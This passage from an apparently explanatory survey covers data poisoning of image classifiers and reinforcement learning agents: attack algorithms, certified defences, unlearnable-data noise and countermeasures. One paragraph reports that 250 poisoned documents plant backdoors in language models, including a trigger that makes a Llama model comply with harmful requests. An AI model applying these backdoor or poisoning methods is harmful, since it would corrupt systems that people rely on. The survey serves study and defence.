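EPA also doesn't depend on which label the attacker wants, so Xu and colleagues define a measure that does, the poisoning distance δ. They compute the gradient that would train a clean network to give the target the attacker's label, and δ is the size of the smallest single step along it that changes the network's output to that label. In eight of the ten classes, the label that was hardest to induce had a larger average δ than the easiest one. The differences were mostly small compared with the variation between images,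 and for horses the order was clearly reversed.

It may be hard to make a classifier mislabel one particular image, but an attacker who can choose among thousands will pick an easy target, and may be able to identify it without running any attacks. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing attacks on the hardest targets and giving the easiest ones the most protection.

### Shares and numbers of poisons

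The benchmark team also tested whether success depends on the share of poisoned images. They kept the share at 1% while increasing the dataset from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisons rose from 5 to 500. Success rates should have stayed level if only the share mattered, or risen if only the number did. Under the conditions of the original papers, feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. Under the benchmark's conditions, neither attack showed a steady trend. Convex Polytope's success rate, for example, rose from 19% with 5 poisons to 33% with 25, then fell to 4% with 500.

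In October 2025, Souly and colleagues did the opposite, keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. Besides the backdoor that needed 250 documents at every model size, they planted one by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again made little difference, and the number of poisoned examples largely determined success.

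Networks train on batches of examples and update their parameters after each batch. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisons into the same batch, the attack needed more of them. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, which would explain why the number of poisons matters more than their share of the training data.

This result concerns backdoors and may not apply to attacks that make a classifier mislabel one unaltered photograph. If that photograph shows a frog, for example, the clean training data contains many similar frogs with the correct label, and adding more of them could well make the attack harder. The benchmark doesn't isolate this effect, because the tests with more clean images also used more poisons.

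For a clean-label attack, the poisons' share of one class may be more informative than their share of the whole dataset. The attacker alters only images from the class they want the model to assign to the target, so 500 poisons make up 1% of CIFAR-10's training set but 10% of that class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so the 0.05% of the dataset that Geiping and colleagues poisoned equals about half the images in one class.

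Few attackers could control that much. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results, depending on the class. Someone who controlled one such website might supply about a tenth of a class, or 0.01% of a dataset with 1,000 classes. An attacker could post images on several sites, but the people building the dataset would still have to collect them.

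### Certificates by majority vote

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) points out that stronger attacks may still emerge despite the benchmark's low success rates. A certificate proves that no attack within a stated budget, including any developed later, can change a given prediction.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtained certificates by dividing the training data. A fixed rule assigns each image to one of k groups using only the image, for example by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after division by k. The defender trains a separate network on each group and classifies a new image by a vote among the networks. Adding or removing one training image changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

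Suppose 11 networks vote on a picture of a frog, and 8 choose "frog" and 3 choose "ship". An attacker who corrupts one group can turn a vote for "frog" into a vote for "ship", making the result 7 to 4. Corrupting a second makes it 6 to 5, and corrupting a third makes it 5 to 6, so "ship" wins. The prediction is therefore safe against any two additions or removals, however clever the attack. In general, if the winning class has v votes and another class has w, the number of changes that the vote can withstand is:

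r = ⌊(v − w − b)/2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and b is 1 if the other class would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The certificate is the smallest r over all the other classes.

Altering an existing image counts as two changes because it removes the original and adds a new version that may fall into a different group. The clean-label attacks described earlier all alter images, so the certificate of two in the example covers only one image altered by such an attack.

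On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi used 3,000 groups of about 20 images each. At least half the test images were certifiably safe against 509 additions or removals, and overall accuracy was 93%. CIFAR-10 was much harder. With 50 groups of about 1,000 images, at least half the test images were certifiably safe against only nine additions or removals. That is enough to cover four altered images, whereas the attacks in the benchmark alter 500. Accuracy was 70%, compared with about 95% for a ResNet-18 trained on the full dataset in the benchmark study.

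Using more groups allows larger certificates, since a certificate can't exceed half the number of groups, but each network then has less training data and makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, moving from 50 groups to 250 reduced accuracy to 56% and the typical certificate to five changes. The extra networks didn't help because their predictions disagreed too much. *Finite Aggregation* reduces this problem by training several networks on each image, in a fixed pattern that still limits how many votes one poisoned image can affect.

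Voting can also protect against backdoors. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee covers an image containing a trigger, provided that the trigger would not fool a classifier trained on clean data.

### The lethal dose conjecture

A certificate proves that a prediction is safe up to some number of poisons, but a better defence might withstand more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for all defences. Suppose even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular image reliably. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisons for that image, up to a constant factor. It assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can add and remove examples.

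If a task takes n examples to learn, a training set of N examples would tolerate on the order of N/n poisons, because a random sample of n examples would then contain about one poison. With 50,000 training examples, that is on the order of 50 poisons for a task that needs 1,000 examples and 500 for a task that needs 100.

Wang and colleagues proved this scaling in a few simplified cases. In one, a perfect feature extractor has already sorted the images into k clusters, one per class, and the learner only has to match labels to clusters. It needs on the order of k examples before it is likely to have seen one from the target's cluster. Since each cluster contains about N/k of the training examples, an attacker can swap the labels of two clusters by altering on the order of N/k examples. The labels then provide no evidence of the original arrangement. Wang and colleagues also proved the scaling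 for inputs whose labels are unrelated to each other, which a learner can only memorise, and for classes that form equally spread, bell-shaped clouds of points.

If the conjecture is true, voting is already close to the best possible defence. A defender can divide N examples into N/n groups of n, each just large enough for its network to learn the task, and the vote then tolerates a number of poisons proportional to N/n. The way to improve the defence is to find networks that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues trained the individual networks with stronger data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the networks then reached the same accuracy with half as much data, which allowed twice as many groups and roughly doubled the certificates. On a set of German traffic signs, the certificates more than tripled. Data efficiency therefore helps, but these results don't prove that no defence could do better.

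The conjecture applies to each test image separately, because some images take more examples to learn than others. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding on CIFAR-10 that the hardest images to poison are those that networks trained on clean data classify most consistently. It does not explain why this pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet.

The conjecture is compatible with the 250-document result because it concerns the best defence, and Souly and colleagues used none. They trained their models in the ordinary way on all the data and found that the number of poisons needed stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew. Under the conjecture, if n stays the same, the number of poisons that the best defence can tolerate grows in proportion to the dataset, but an undefended learner may tolerate far fewer.

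*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) warns against extending the conjecture from single images to a classifier's overall accuracy. Changing two predictions may require different poisons, so an attacker with a limited budget may be unable to change both. Levine and Feizi's certified accuracies have the same limitation because they assume the attacker can use the whole budget separately on each test image.

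## Lowering an image classifier's overall accuracy

An availability attack has to change thousands of a classifier's predictions, while a targeted attack has to change only one. Its success depends mostly on how many clean images remain in the training set. An outsider can usually add only a small share of the data, and the network can still learn the classes from the rest. An attacker who can alter every image before training can reduce accuracy almost to chance, with changes that people do not notice.

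### Adding a small share of images

Wrong labels alone do little harm to neural networks. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) added mislabelled images equal to 3% of the MNIST training set, which lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Adding as many mislabelled images as clean ones lowered it by 0.07 points.

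They then treated poisoning as a game between a leader and a follower, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The attacker leads by choosing the poisons, and the victim follows by training on the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker wants a high loss on clean images held out of training. This is the two-level problem again. With T as the victim's training loss, A as the attacker's loss and θ as the victim's parameters, the attacker needs the derivative:

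dA/dP = −(∂²T/∂P∂θ)(∂²T/∂θ²)⁻¹(∂A/∂θ)

The last factor measures how the attacker's loss depends on the parameters, and the other two measure how the poisons change the parameters. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian. Lu and colleagues avoided computing this inverse by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds the product of the last two factors without building the matrix. Each step of the method takes time proportional to the number of parameters.

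The attack runs as follows:

1. Train a generator, a network that takes a training image with its label and reproduces the image.
2. Train a copy of the victim on clean data.
3. Change the generator's parameters by one step in the direction that raises the victim's loss on held-out images.
4. Train the victim's copy for 20 steps on the clean images and the generator's current output.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 200 epochs, then train a new victim from scratch on the clean images and the final poisons.

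The generator makes all the poisons together, so making more of them takes no more time. An older attack that made them one by one took 2,153 hours to lower the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points. The generator-based attack took 75 hours and lowered it by 1.11 points, with poisons that kept their correct labels.

The attacker's objective made a large difference. In a simpler version of the game, the attacker tries to raise the victim's training loss instead of its loss on held-out images. These poisons increased the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.42 points, because a model can have a high loss on the poisons and still classify clean images correctly.

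### Starting from a damaged model

A year later, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, caused much larger losses in accuracy by choosing the damaged network first. They edited a trained network's parameters directly, which a poisoning attacker cannot do, and then looked for poisons that would make ordinary training arrive at those parameters.

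Training settles where the gradients of all the training images sum to zero. In an attack called gradient cancelling, attackers therefore compute the average gradient of the clean images at the damaged parameters they want the model to reach, then adjust the poisons' pixels until the poisons' gradients cancel it. This is similar to the gradient matching used in targeted attacks, but the poisons have to match the size of a gradient as well as its direction.

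The table gives accuracy losses in percentage points. Each budget is a percentage of the number of clean images, so 3% means three poisons for every 100 clean images, and 100% means that poisons make up half the training set.

| Victim and dataset | Clean accuracy | Leader-follower attack, 3% | Gradient cancelling, 3% | Gradient cancelling, 10% | Gradient cancelling, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
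| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

The older attack was evidently far from the best possible, as Engstrom and colleagues also showed using exact derivatives. But adding more poisons soon has little further effect. For ResNet-18, using 33 times as many poisons increased the accuracy loss only from 13.73 points to 18.33. One reason is the choice of damaged parameters, since the edited network that the attack was meant to reproduce had itself lost only 21.69 points.

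These figures also overstate what an outsider could achieve. The attacker had the clean training data and knew the victim's architecture. The poisons' pixel values could also fall outside the range found in the clean images, which is impossible for an ordinary photograph on a website. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisons to that range on MNIST, poisoning with the 3% budget lowered logistic regression's accuracy by about 11 points instead of 23, and the convolutional network's by 5.87 instead of 9.55.

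Defences helped only partly. Sever, a method that removes the training records with the most unusual gradients, reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss from 9.55 points to 5.55. Lu and colleagues also tried Levine and Feizi's vote among networks trained on separate groups of images. With 3,000 groups and a poisoning budget of 0.8%, voting reduced the loss from 2.77 points to 1.52. But it also lowered accuracy on clean data from 99.13% to 93.15%, a larger drop than the attack caused without the defence.

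### Parameters that a small share cannot reach

Lu and colleagues also proved that some damaged parameters are out of reach until the share of poisons passes a threshold. Let w be the parameters the attacker wants, g the average gradient of the clean records at w, h the average gradient of the poisons, and ε the number of poisons per clean record. Training can settle at w only if g + εh = 0. Taking the inner product of each term with w gives:

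w · g = −ε(w · h)

In logistic regression with two classes, each record has a margin m, which is positive if the model classifies the record correctly and negative if not. A record contributes −m/(1 + eᵐ) to the inner product. The contribution of a misclassified record is positive and grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative. For a correctly classified record, it is negative and reaches its minimum of −0.278 at a margin of about 1.28, then returns towards zero as the margin grows.

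A damaged model that gets many clean records badly wrong therefore has a large w · g, and each poison can offset at most 0.278 of it, however extreme the poison is. This gives the lower bound:

ε ≥ max(w · g, 0) / W(1/e), where W(1/e) ≈ 0.278

W is Lambert's function, defined by W(z)e^(W(z)) = z. For c classes the denominator is W((c − 1)/e), which equals W(1/e) when c is 2. The poisons make up ε/(1 + ε) of the whole training set.

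Suppose the damaged parameters give every clean record a margin of either 2 or −2. Each correctly classified record then contributes −0.238, and each misclassified record contributes 1.762.

| Clean records the damaged model gets wrong | w · g | Minimum poisons per clean record | Minimum share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.04 | No minimum | No minimum |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.58 | 37% |
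| 50% | 0.76 | 2.7 | 73% |

Least-squares regression has no such threshold. A record's influence on the fit grows without limit as its error grows, so an attacker who can choose any values can produce any parameters with an arbitrarily small share of poisoned records.

The bound applies to particular parameters and does not limit how far an attacker can lower accuracy. If the attacker divides all the parameters in the last row by 20, the model makes the same mistakes, but its margins shrink to 0.1 and −0.1. The minimum number of poisons per clean record then falls from 2.7 to 0.009. Those poisons would have to lie far outside the range of the clean data, because such small parameters give ordinary records tiny margins. An attacker who can submit only valid images may be unable to use them.

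The experiments support this reading. On MNIST, Lu and colleagues targeted logistic regression parameters that lowered accuracy by 70.87 points and had a threshold of 1.15 poisoned images per clean image. With a budget of 3%, gradient cancelling did not reach those parameters, but it still lowered the victim's accuracy by 22.97 points.

For a neural network, passing the threshold is necessary but may not be enough. Lu and colleagues report thresholds between 0.98 and 2.48 poisons per clean image for their networks. They calculated these with the two-class denominator because they found it predicted success better. The bound they proved for ten classes is about a quarter as high. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it is roughly 0.33 instead of 1.29.

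The damage from poisoning depends on the dataset as well as the attacker's budget. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* examines why the same attacks do severe damage to linear classifiers on some datasets and barely affect them on others. Linear learners resist poisoning when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can place poisons only within a small region. The paper's proofs cover classes whose points follow a bell-shaped distribution.

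The classifier with two means shows the same effects. With 99 clean points in class A, an attacker adding points at 10 needed 25 poisons to move the boundary past 6. If class B varies less, so that its test points start at 8, the attacker needs 149 poisons to cause the first error. An attacker who can place points at 100 needs only 7 to cause that same error.

### Perturbing every image

If the attacker alters the whole training set, the poisons have no clean gradients to cancel. The two-level problem then has no clean data D, and the victim minimises T(θ; P) alone. Researchers call such a dataset unlearnable data. The images keep their correct labels, and in most experiments no pixel changes by more than 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale.

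Most of this research is about protecting images from being used for training without permission. The owner perturbs the images before publishing them, so that anyone who trains on them gets a useless classifier. These papers often call the owner the defender and the unauthorised trainer the attacker, although the owner is the one poisoning the data.

Error-minimising noise, which Hanxun Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the training images too easy. The owner solves:

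min over θ and δ of Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

δᵢ is the noise added to image xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ is the loss on one image. The owner trains a surrogate for a few steps on the noisy images, changes the noise to lower the surrogate's loss further, clips the noise to the limit, and repeats. The noise gradually comes to encode the label. A new network trained on these images soon learns the code and its loss approaches zero, which leaves little error from which to learn what a frog looks like. Clean test images do not contain the code, so the network has learned little it can use to classify them.

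To make error-maximising noise, the owner instead takes a trained classifier, keeps it fixed, and alters each training image until the classifier gets it wrong. The altered images are ordinary adversarial examples. In one version, the owner pushes each image towards a chosen wrong class. A picture of a frog might acquire faint features that the classifier associates with ships, while keeping the label "frog". A new network trained on these images can learn that the features indicate a frog, and then label real ships as frogs. The noise has to be well optimised. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that adversarial examples made with 20 optimisation steps do not mislead a network during training, but examples made with 250 steps do.

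Other methods add patterns that a linear classifier can tell apart, such as one fixed pattern for each class. Some need no surrogate at all. Liu and colleagues use a linear surrogate f, which they first train on the clean images. They then choose the noise for each image to minimise:

λ CE(f(δ), y) + (1 − λ) KL(f(x − δ), uniform)

CE is the ordinary classification loss, and it is small when f can predict the label from the noise alone. KL measures how far f's output for the altered image is from equal probabilities for all classes, so it is small when f can no longer classify the image. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.9 and publish x − δ. Every published image therefore contains the reverse of a pattern tied to its label, which a new network can learn more easily than the picture itself.

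Making this noise for CIFAR-10 took less than one GPU-minute, compared with more than 15 GPU-hours for one of the earlier methods. A ResNet-18 trained on the noisy images classified 12.77% of clean test images correctly, down from 92.11% after training on clean data. On 100 classes of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 66% to 2.26%.

### Why networks follow the false cue

The usual explanation is that a network learns whichever cue lowers its loss fastest, and a simple pattern is easier to learn than an animal's appearance. Liu and colleagues add that unlearnable data make deep networks behave more like linear models. They found this even with older kinds of noise that weren't designed to have this effect, and suggest that it reduces the network's ability to learn meaningful features.

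Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, dispute that linear patterns fully explain the effect. Linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images still classify more than 30% of clean test images correctly, while deep networks can fall to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Some effective noise is also hard for a linear classifier to separate, and one kind, in which each pixel's noise depends on neighbouring pixels, is even less separable than the clean images. These findings are evidence against the idea that all such noise is a linear code, but weaker evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim, which concerns how the trained network behaves.

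Zhu and colleagues propose mutual information as a better explanation. Here it measures how much knowing a network's features for the altered images reduces uncertainty about its features for the clean ones. Across the methods they tested, larger drops in mutual information generally went with larger drops in accuracy (rank correlation 0.78).

The causation behind this correlation could run the other way, because a network that ignores the content of images will produce unrelated features. But deliberately reducing the mutual information, by adding a term for this to the objective of error-minimising noise, lowered the victim's accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. This is better evidence that lower mutual information reduces accuracy, although the extra term could have strengthened the noise in other ways.

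Mutual Information Unlearnable Examples (MI-UE) alters the images of each class so that they are almost identical in feature space, while keeping the classes apart. A ResNet-18 trained on MI-UE images had 9.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Halving the limit on pixel changes to 4 levels barely changed the accuracy, which was 10.49%.

How easy a cue is to learn also depends on the network. Error-maximising noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.21%, but a two-layer network trained on the same images reached 55.78%, close to its 56.15% on clean ones. Using a shallow network would still be a bad defence, because shallow networks classify photographs poorly even without the noise.

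### When some of the images are clean

Unlearnable data lose most of their effect when the training set also contains clean images. Lu and colleagues (2022) measured this by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise added to different shares of the images.

| Share of training images with noise | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% |
| 40% | 93.10% |
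| 60% | 91.90% |
| 80% | 86.85% |
| 100% | 19.93% |

The added pattern is enough to predict the labels of the noisy images but is missing from the clean ones. To fit the clean images too, the network has to learn what the classes look like, which also helps it classify the test images. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that unlearnable data cannot lower accuracy much when they make up only part of a dataset.

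The same weakness makes this noise useless to an outsider. When Lu and colleagues added images with error-minimising noise equal to 3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 0.19 points. Their leader-follower attack, which takes the clean data into account, lowered it by 5.54 points with the same number of added images. Even an outsider who added one image for every clean image would control only half the training set, which the table shows has little effect.

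An owner who publishes an entire dataset, such as a hospital releasing scans or a company releasing product photographs, can perturb every image before release. Poisoning all of the training data is then realistic, provided that no clean copies are already in circulation and the trainer uses no other source. Someone posting their own holiday pictures can also perturb all of them, but a company that collects images from millions of people will mix them with clean photographs of the same kinds of objects, and its classifier will learn the classes from those.

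Face recognition is an intermediate case, because each person can be a separate class. A person who perturbs every photograph they post might perturb all the images in their class, unless older photographs or pictures taken by friends are also online.

### Augmentation, compression and adversarial training

A trainer who has only the altered images can try to remove the noise or make the network ignore it. Results depend heavily on the set-up. Even without countermeasures, ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise had accuracies of 16.42%, 19.93%, 24.17% and 24.82% in four papers. The next table therefore uses only figures from Zhu and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 throughout. Higher numbers mean the trainer recovered more accuracy.

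| Noise in the training images | Ordinary training | CutMix | Adversarial training, 8 levels | JPEG, quality 10 | AVA | D-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 96.43% | 85.10% | 83.12% | 89.15% | 93.29% |
| Error-minimising | 24.17% | 24.08% | 84.57% | 82.94% | 86.62% | 91.42% |
| Robust error-minimising | 22.94% | 24.44% | 85.99% | 82.20% | 86.28% | 86.38% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 10.17% | 70.56% | 81.93% | 86.18% | 84.86% |

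CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels, hardly helps, probably because the noise covers the whole image and enough of it survives in each piece. Augmentations that destroy the noise pattern can work much better. In Liu and colleagues' tests, turning the images grey raised accuracy with error-minimising noise from 24.82% to 89.15%, as high as with clean grey images. With the robust version of the noise, accuracy reached only 69.35%.

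In adversarial training, the trainer repeatedly finds the small change to each image that most increases the network's loss and trains on the changed image. If these changes can be as large as the owner's noise, the network cannot depend on a pattern that the changes could erase. The procedure is slow, and it lowers accuracy even when the training images contain no added noise, from 94.45% to 85.10% on CIFAR-10.

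Owners have responded with noise designed to remain effective after the trainer changes the images. One type, robust error-minimising noise, does this by keeping the loss low. It works when the trainer's changes are limited to 4 levels, where accuracy was 39.45%, but fails at 8. Another method, MI-UE, remained partly effective at both limits, with accuracies of 31.79% and 70.56%. At a limit of 6 levels, accuracy was 45.55% with MI-UE and above 75% with every other method in the comparison.

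JPEG compression is very easy to apply and worked against every kind of noise that Zhu and colleagues tried. It discards fine detail, which includes most of the noise. At quality 10 it also visibly damaged the pictures, and accuracy with clean images fell to 83.12%.

AVA and D-VAE rebuild the images with generative models. AVA uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and D-VAE, from 2024, uses an autoencoder that separates the noise from the picture. Against error-minimising noise, D-VAE recovered about 67 of the 70 percentage points of accuracy that ordinary training had lost. MI-UE withstood D-VAE better than the other poisoning methods tested, but AVA restored accuracy on MI-UE data to 86.18%.

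### Pretrained weights

Most of these experiments train the victim from random parameters, but many people start from a pretrained network. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that pretraining alone defeats much unlearnable data. They added several kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images and trained ResNet-18 on each version, once from random parameters and once from parameters pretrained on ImageNet.

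| Noise in the training images | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game Unlearnable Examples | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

One kind of noise barely lowered the pretrained network's accuracy, which was 84.10% with clean images. A pretrained network already has features for fur, wings and wheels, and connecting these to the labels is about as easy as learning the added pattern. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time. The more layers they replaced, the more the noise lowered accuracy.

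How much pretraining helps depends on the network and the task. Game Unlearnable Examples still held a pretrained ResNet-18 to 23.17% accuracy, but a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42%. ImageNet features helped less on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, where the noise that had failed on CIFAR-10 kept the pretrained ResNet-18 to 41.15%, compared with 90.96% on clean images.

Li and colleagues designed BAIT to overcome pretraining by making each class's pattern strong enough to override the picture. The owner starts with a pretrained surrogate and alternates between two steps:

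1. Train the surrogate on images that have their own class's pattern and their correct label, as the victim will.
2. Put the ship pattern on a picture of a frog, for example, and adjust the pattern until the surrogate answers "ship". Do the same for other pairs of classes.

The wrong class is first the one the surrogate most easily confuses with the right class, then a random class, and finally the least similar class. The pretrained victim's accuracy was 23.68% with only the first stage and 14.40% with all three. A pattern that can make a pretrained network classify a frog as a ship is a stronger cue than the features the network already has, so the victim learns the pattern even if it was pretrained.

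BAIT also remained effective under augmentation and moderate compression. The pretrained victim's accuracy was 14.58% with CutMix and 27.48% with JPEG compression at quality 20. At quality 10, it rose to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way. Li and colleagues argue that compression this strong visibly degrades the images, but a trainer who only wants a working classifier may accept that.

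BAIT and MI-UE are both from 2026, and neither paper compares its method with the other. Timing also favours the trainer, because the owner has to choose the noise before publishing and cannot change the copies that others have downloaded. The trainer can wait for better countermeasures, try several, and keep whichever gives the highest accuracy on a few clean photographs.

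## Changing an agent's policy through its rewards

Someone attacking a reinforcement learning agent may be able to keep intervening while the agent learns, unlike someone who poisons an image dataset. Even an attacker who can only edit recorded data often has an easier optimisation problem than one who poisons images.

At each step, the agent is in a state s, such as a position on a map, and takes an action a. It receives a numerical reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities form a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives an action for every state, and the agent tries to learn the policy that brings the most reward over time.

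Many agents discount future rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its size, where γ is below 1. The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow if the agent then acts as well as possible:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

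*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two states, A and B. In either state, the agent gets a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving to the other state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Moving once and then staying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent stays.

Now suppose an attacker raises the reward for staying in B from 1 to 1.2. Staying in B forever is then worth 12, and moving there from A is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. An agent in A now does better by moving to B, although none of the rewards available in A have changed. Altering a reward changes the Q-value of every action that can lead to it, with a smaller effect the more steps away the reward is.

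### Recorded data

In batch reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Ma and colleagues considered an attacker who can change only the rewards and wants the agent to learn a target policy π†. The agent estimates the reward for each state and action by averaging the recorded rewards, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each next state follows. It then computes the best policy for this estimated environment.

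The attacker looks for the smallest change from the original rewards r⁰ to poisoned rewards r:

min over r of ‖r − r⁰‖, subject to

- R̂(s, a) = the average of r over the records of action a in state s
- Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′))
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

R̂ and P̂ are the victim's estimates, and the margin ε makes the target action strictly better than the alternatives. The second condition replaces the maximum in the usual formula for Q-values with the value of the target action, which is allowed because the third condition makes that action the best one. Without the maximum, all the conditions are linear, so the problem is convex and standard software can find the global optimum. This is the same two-level problem as before, but the victim's training is simple enough to write as a few equations.

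A solution always exists, because the attacker can choose the Q-values first and then calculate the rewards that produce them. To give every target action a Q-value of ε and every other action a Q-value of 0, the attacker sets their rewards to (1 − γ)ε and −γε respectively. An attacker who can set rewards to any number can therefore induce any target policy, though the new rewards may be far from the originals.

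In the two-state example, suppose the target policy is to move in both states, with a margin of 1. If the data contain one record for each state and action, the smallest successful attack lowers both rewards for staying to 0 and raises both rewards for moving to 1. Moving then has a value of 10 and staying has a value of 9. Each of the four rewards changes by 1, so the total change is 2, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

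Ma and colleagues also proved upper and lower bounds on how much the attacker must change the rewards. Both bounds are proportional to the amount by which the target action's original Q-value falls short of the best alternative's, plus the margin, in the state where this sum is largest. The attacker can therefore estimate the required change before solving the problem. If every record appeared twice, the attacker would have to make the same changes to twice as many rewards. More clean data similarly required more poisons in the two-means classifier.

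In the larger tests, the attacks needed fairly small changes to the rewards. Measured as above, a change of about 12% of the size of the original rewards made the agent take a different route in one grid-world task, and a change of 3% made it go to a different goal in another. The attacks generally changed rewards near the starting point most, because those rewards contribute more to the Q-values there. A third victim learned to steer a simulated vehicle from 400 records, and changing the rewards by 0.6% made it drive to a destination the attacker had chosen. This victim could learn only a restricted class of steering rules, so the attacker had to choose a target rule from that class.

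### Paying only when the agent departs from the target

An online agent learns while it acts, so an attack that intercepts its rewards is measured by the total change it makes to them over time. The attack that requires the smallest change to recorded data can then require a very large total change. In the two-state example, that attack raises the reward for moving by 1. Even after the agent has learned to move, the attacker has to keep adding 1 at every step forever, or the agent will learn the true reward.

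A better online attack leaves the rewards for the target actions unchanged and lowers the rewards for the alternatives. Here the attacker lowers the reward for staying from 1 to −1 and leaves the reward for moving at 0, so moving is again better by 1. This attack would change the four recorded rewards by 2.83 instead of 2, but online it changes nothing whenever the agent moves.

The total cost depends on how often the agent stays. Learning theorists measure an agent's regret, which is the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collected. Many algorithms, known as no-regret learners, guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, often in proportion to √T, so regret per step approaches zero. In the poisoned environment, the target policy is the best one, and each decision to stay adds 1 to the regret. If regret is at most 20√T, the agent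 stays at most 20,000 times in a million steps, and the attack's total cost is at most 40,000. The attack that also changes target actions would cost about a million. After 100 million steps, the first attack would cost at most 400,000 and the second about 100 million.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, proved a general version of this argument for agents that maximise average reward. The attacker has to know the environment's rewards and transitions, but doesn't need to know the agent's algorithm, only that the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. The same regret guarantee that makes the agent good at finding the best policy also limits how many rewards the attacker has to falsify, because the agent explores less.

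They also showed how to find the changes efficiently. With two actions and 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, and the target policy has to beat all the others by the margin. But it is enough to check the 100 policies that differ from the target in a single state, because if the target beats each of those by the margin, it beats all the others by that much too.

In simulations with four states, attacks that did not change the rewards for target actions made an agent using UCRL, a standard no-regret algorithm, follow the target policy. The average cost of these attacks per step fell towards zero. The total cost of attacks that could change any reward grew in proportion to time.

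### Changing where actions lead

Some attackers can influence transitions more easily than rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a company that uses reinforcement learning to manage its inventory, where the next state depends on market supply and demand.

Transition attacks do not always work. In the two-state example, staying gives a reward of 1 in both states, and no action gives more. The agent can get the maximum reward by staying wherever the attacker sends it, so no change to the transitions will make it move. In general, the attacker needs some states to be worse than others. Rakhsha and colleagues construct an attack that makes non-target actions more likely to lead to the state with the lowest value under the target policy and leaves the transitions for target actions unchanged.

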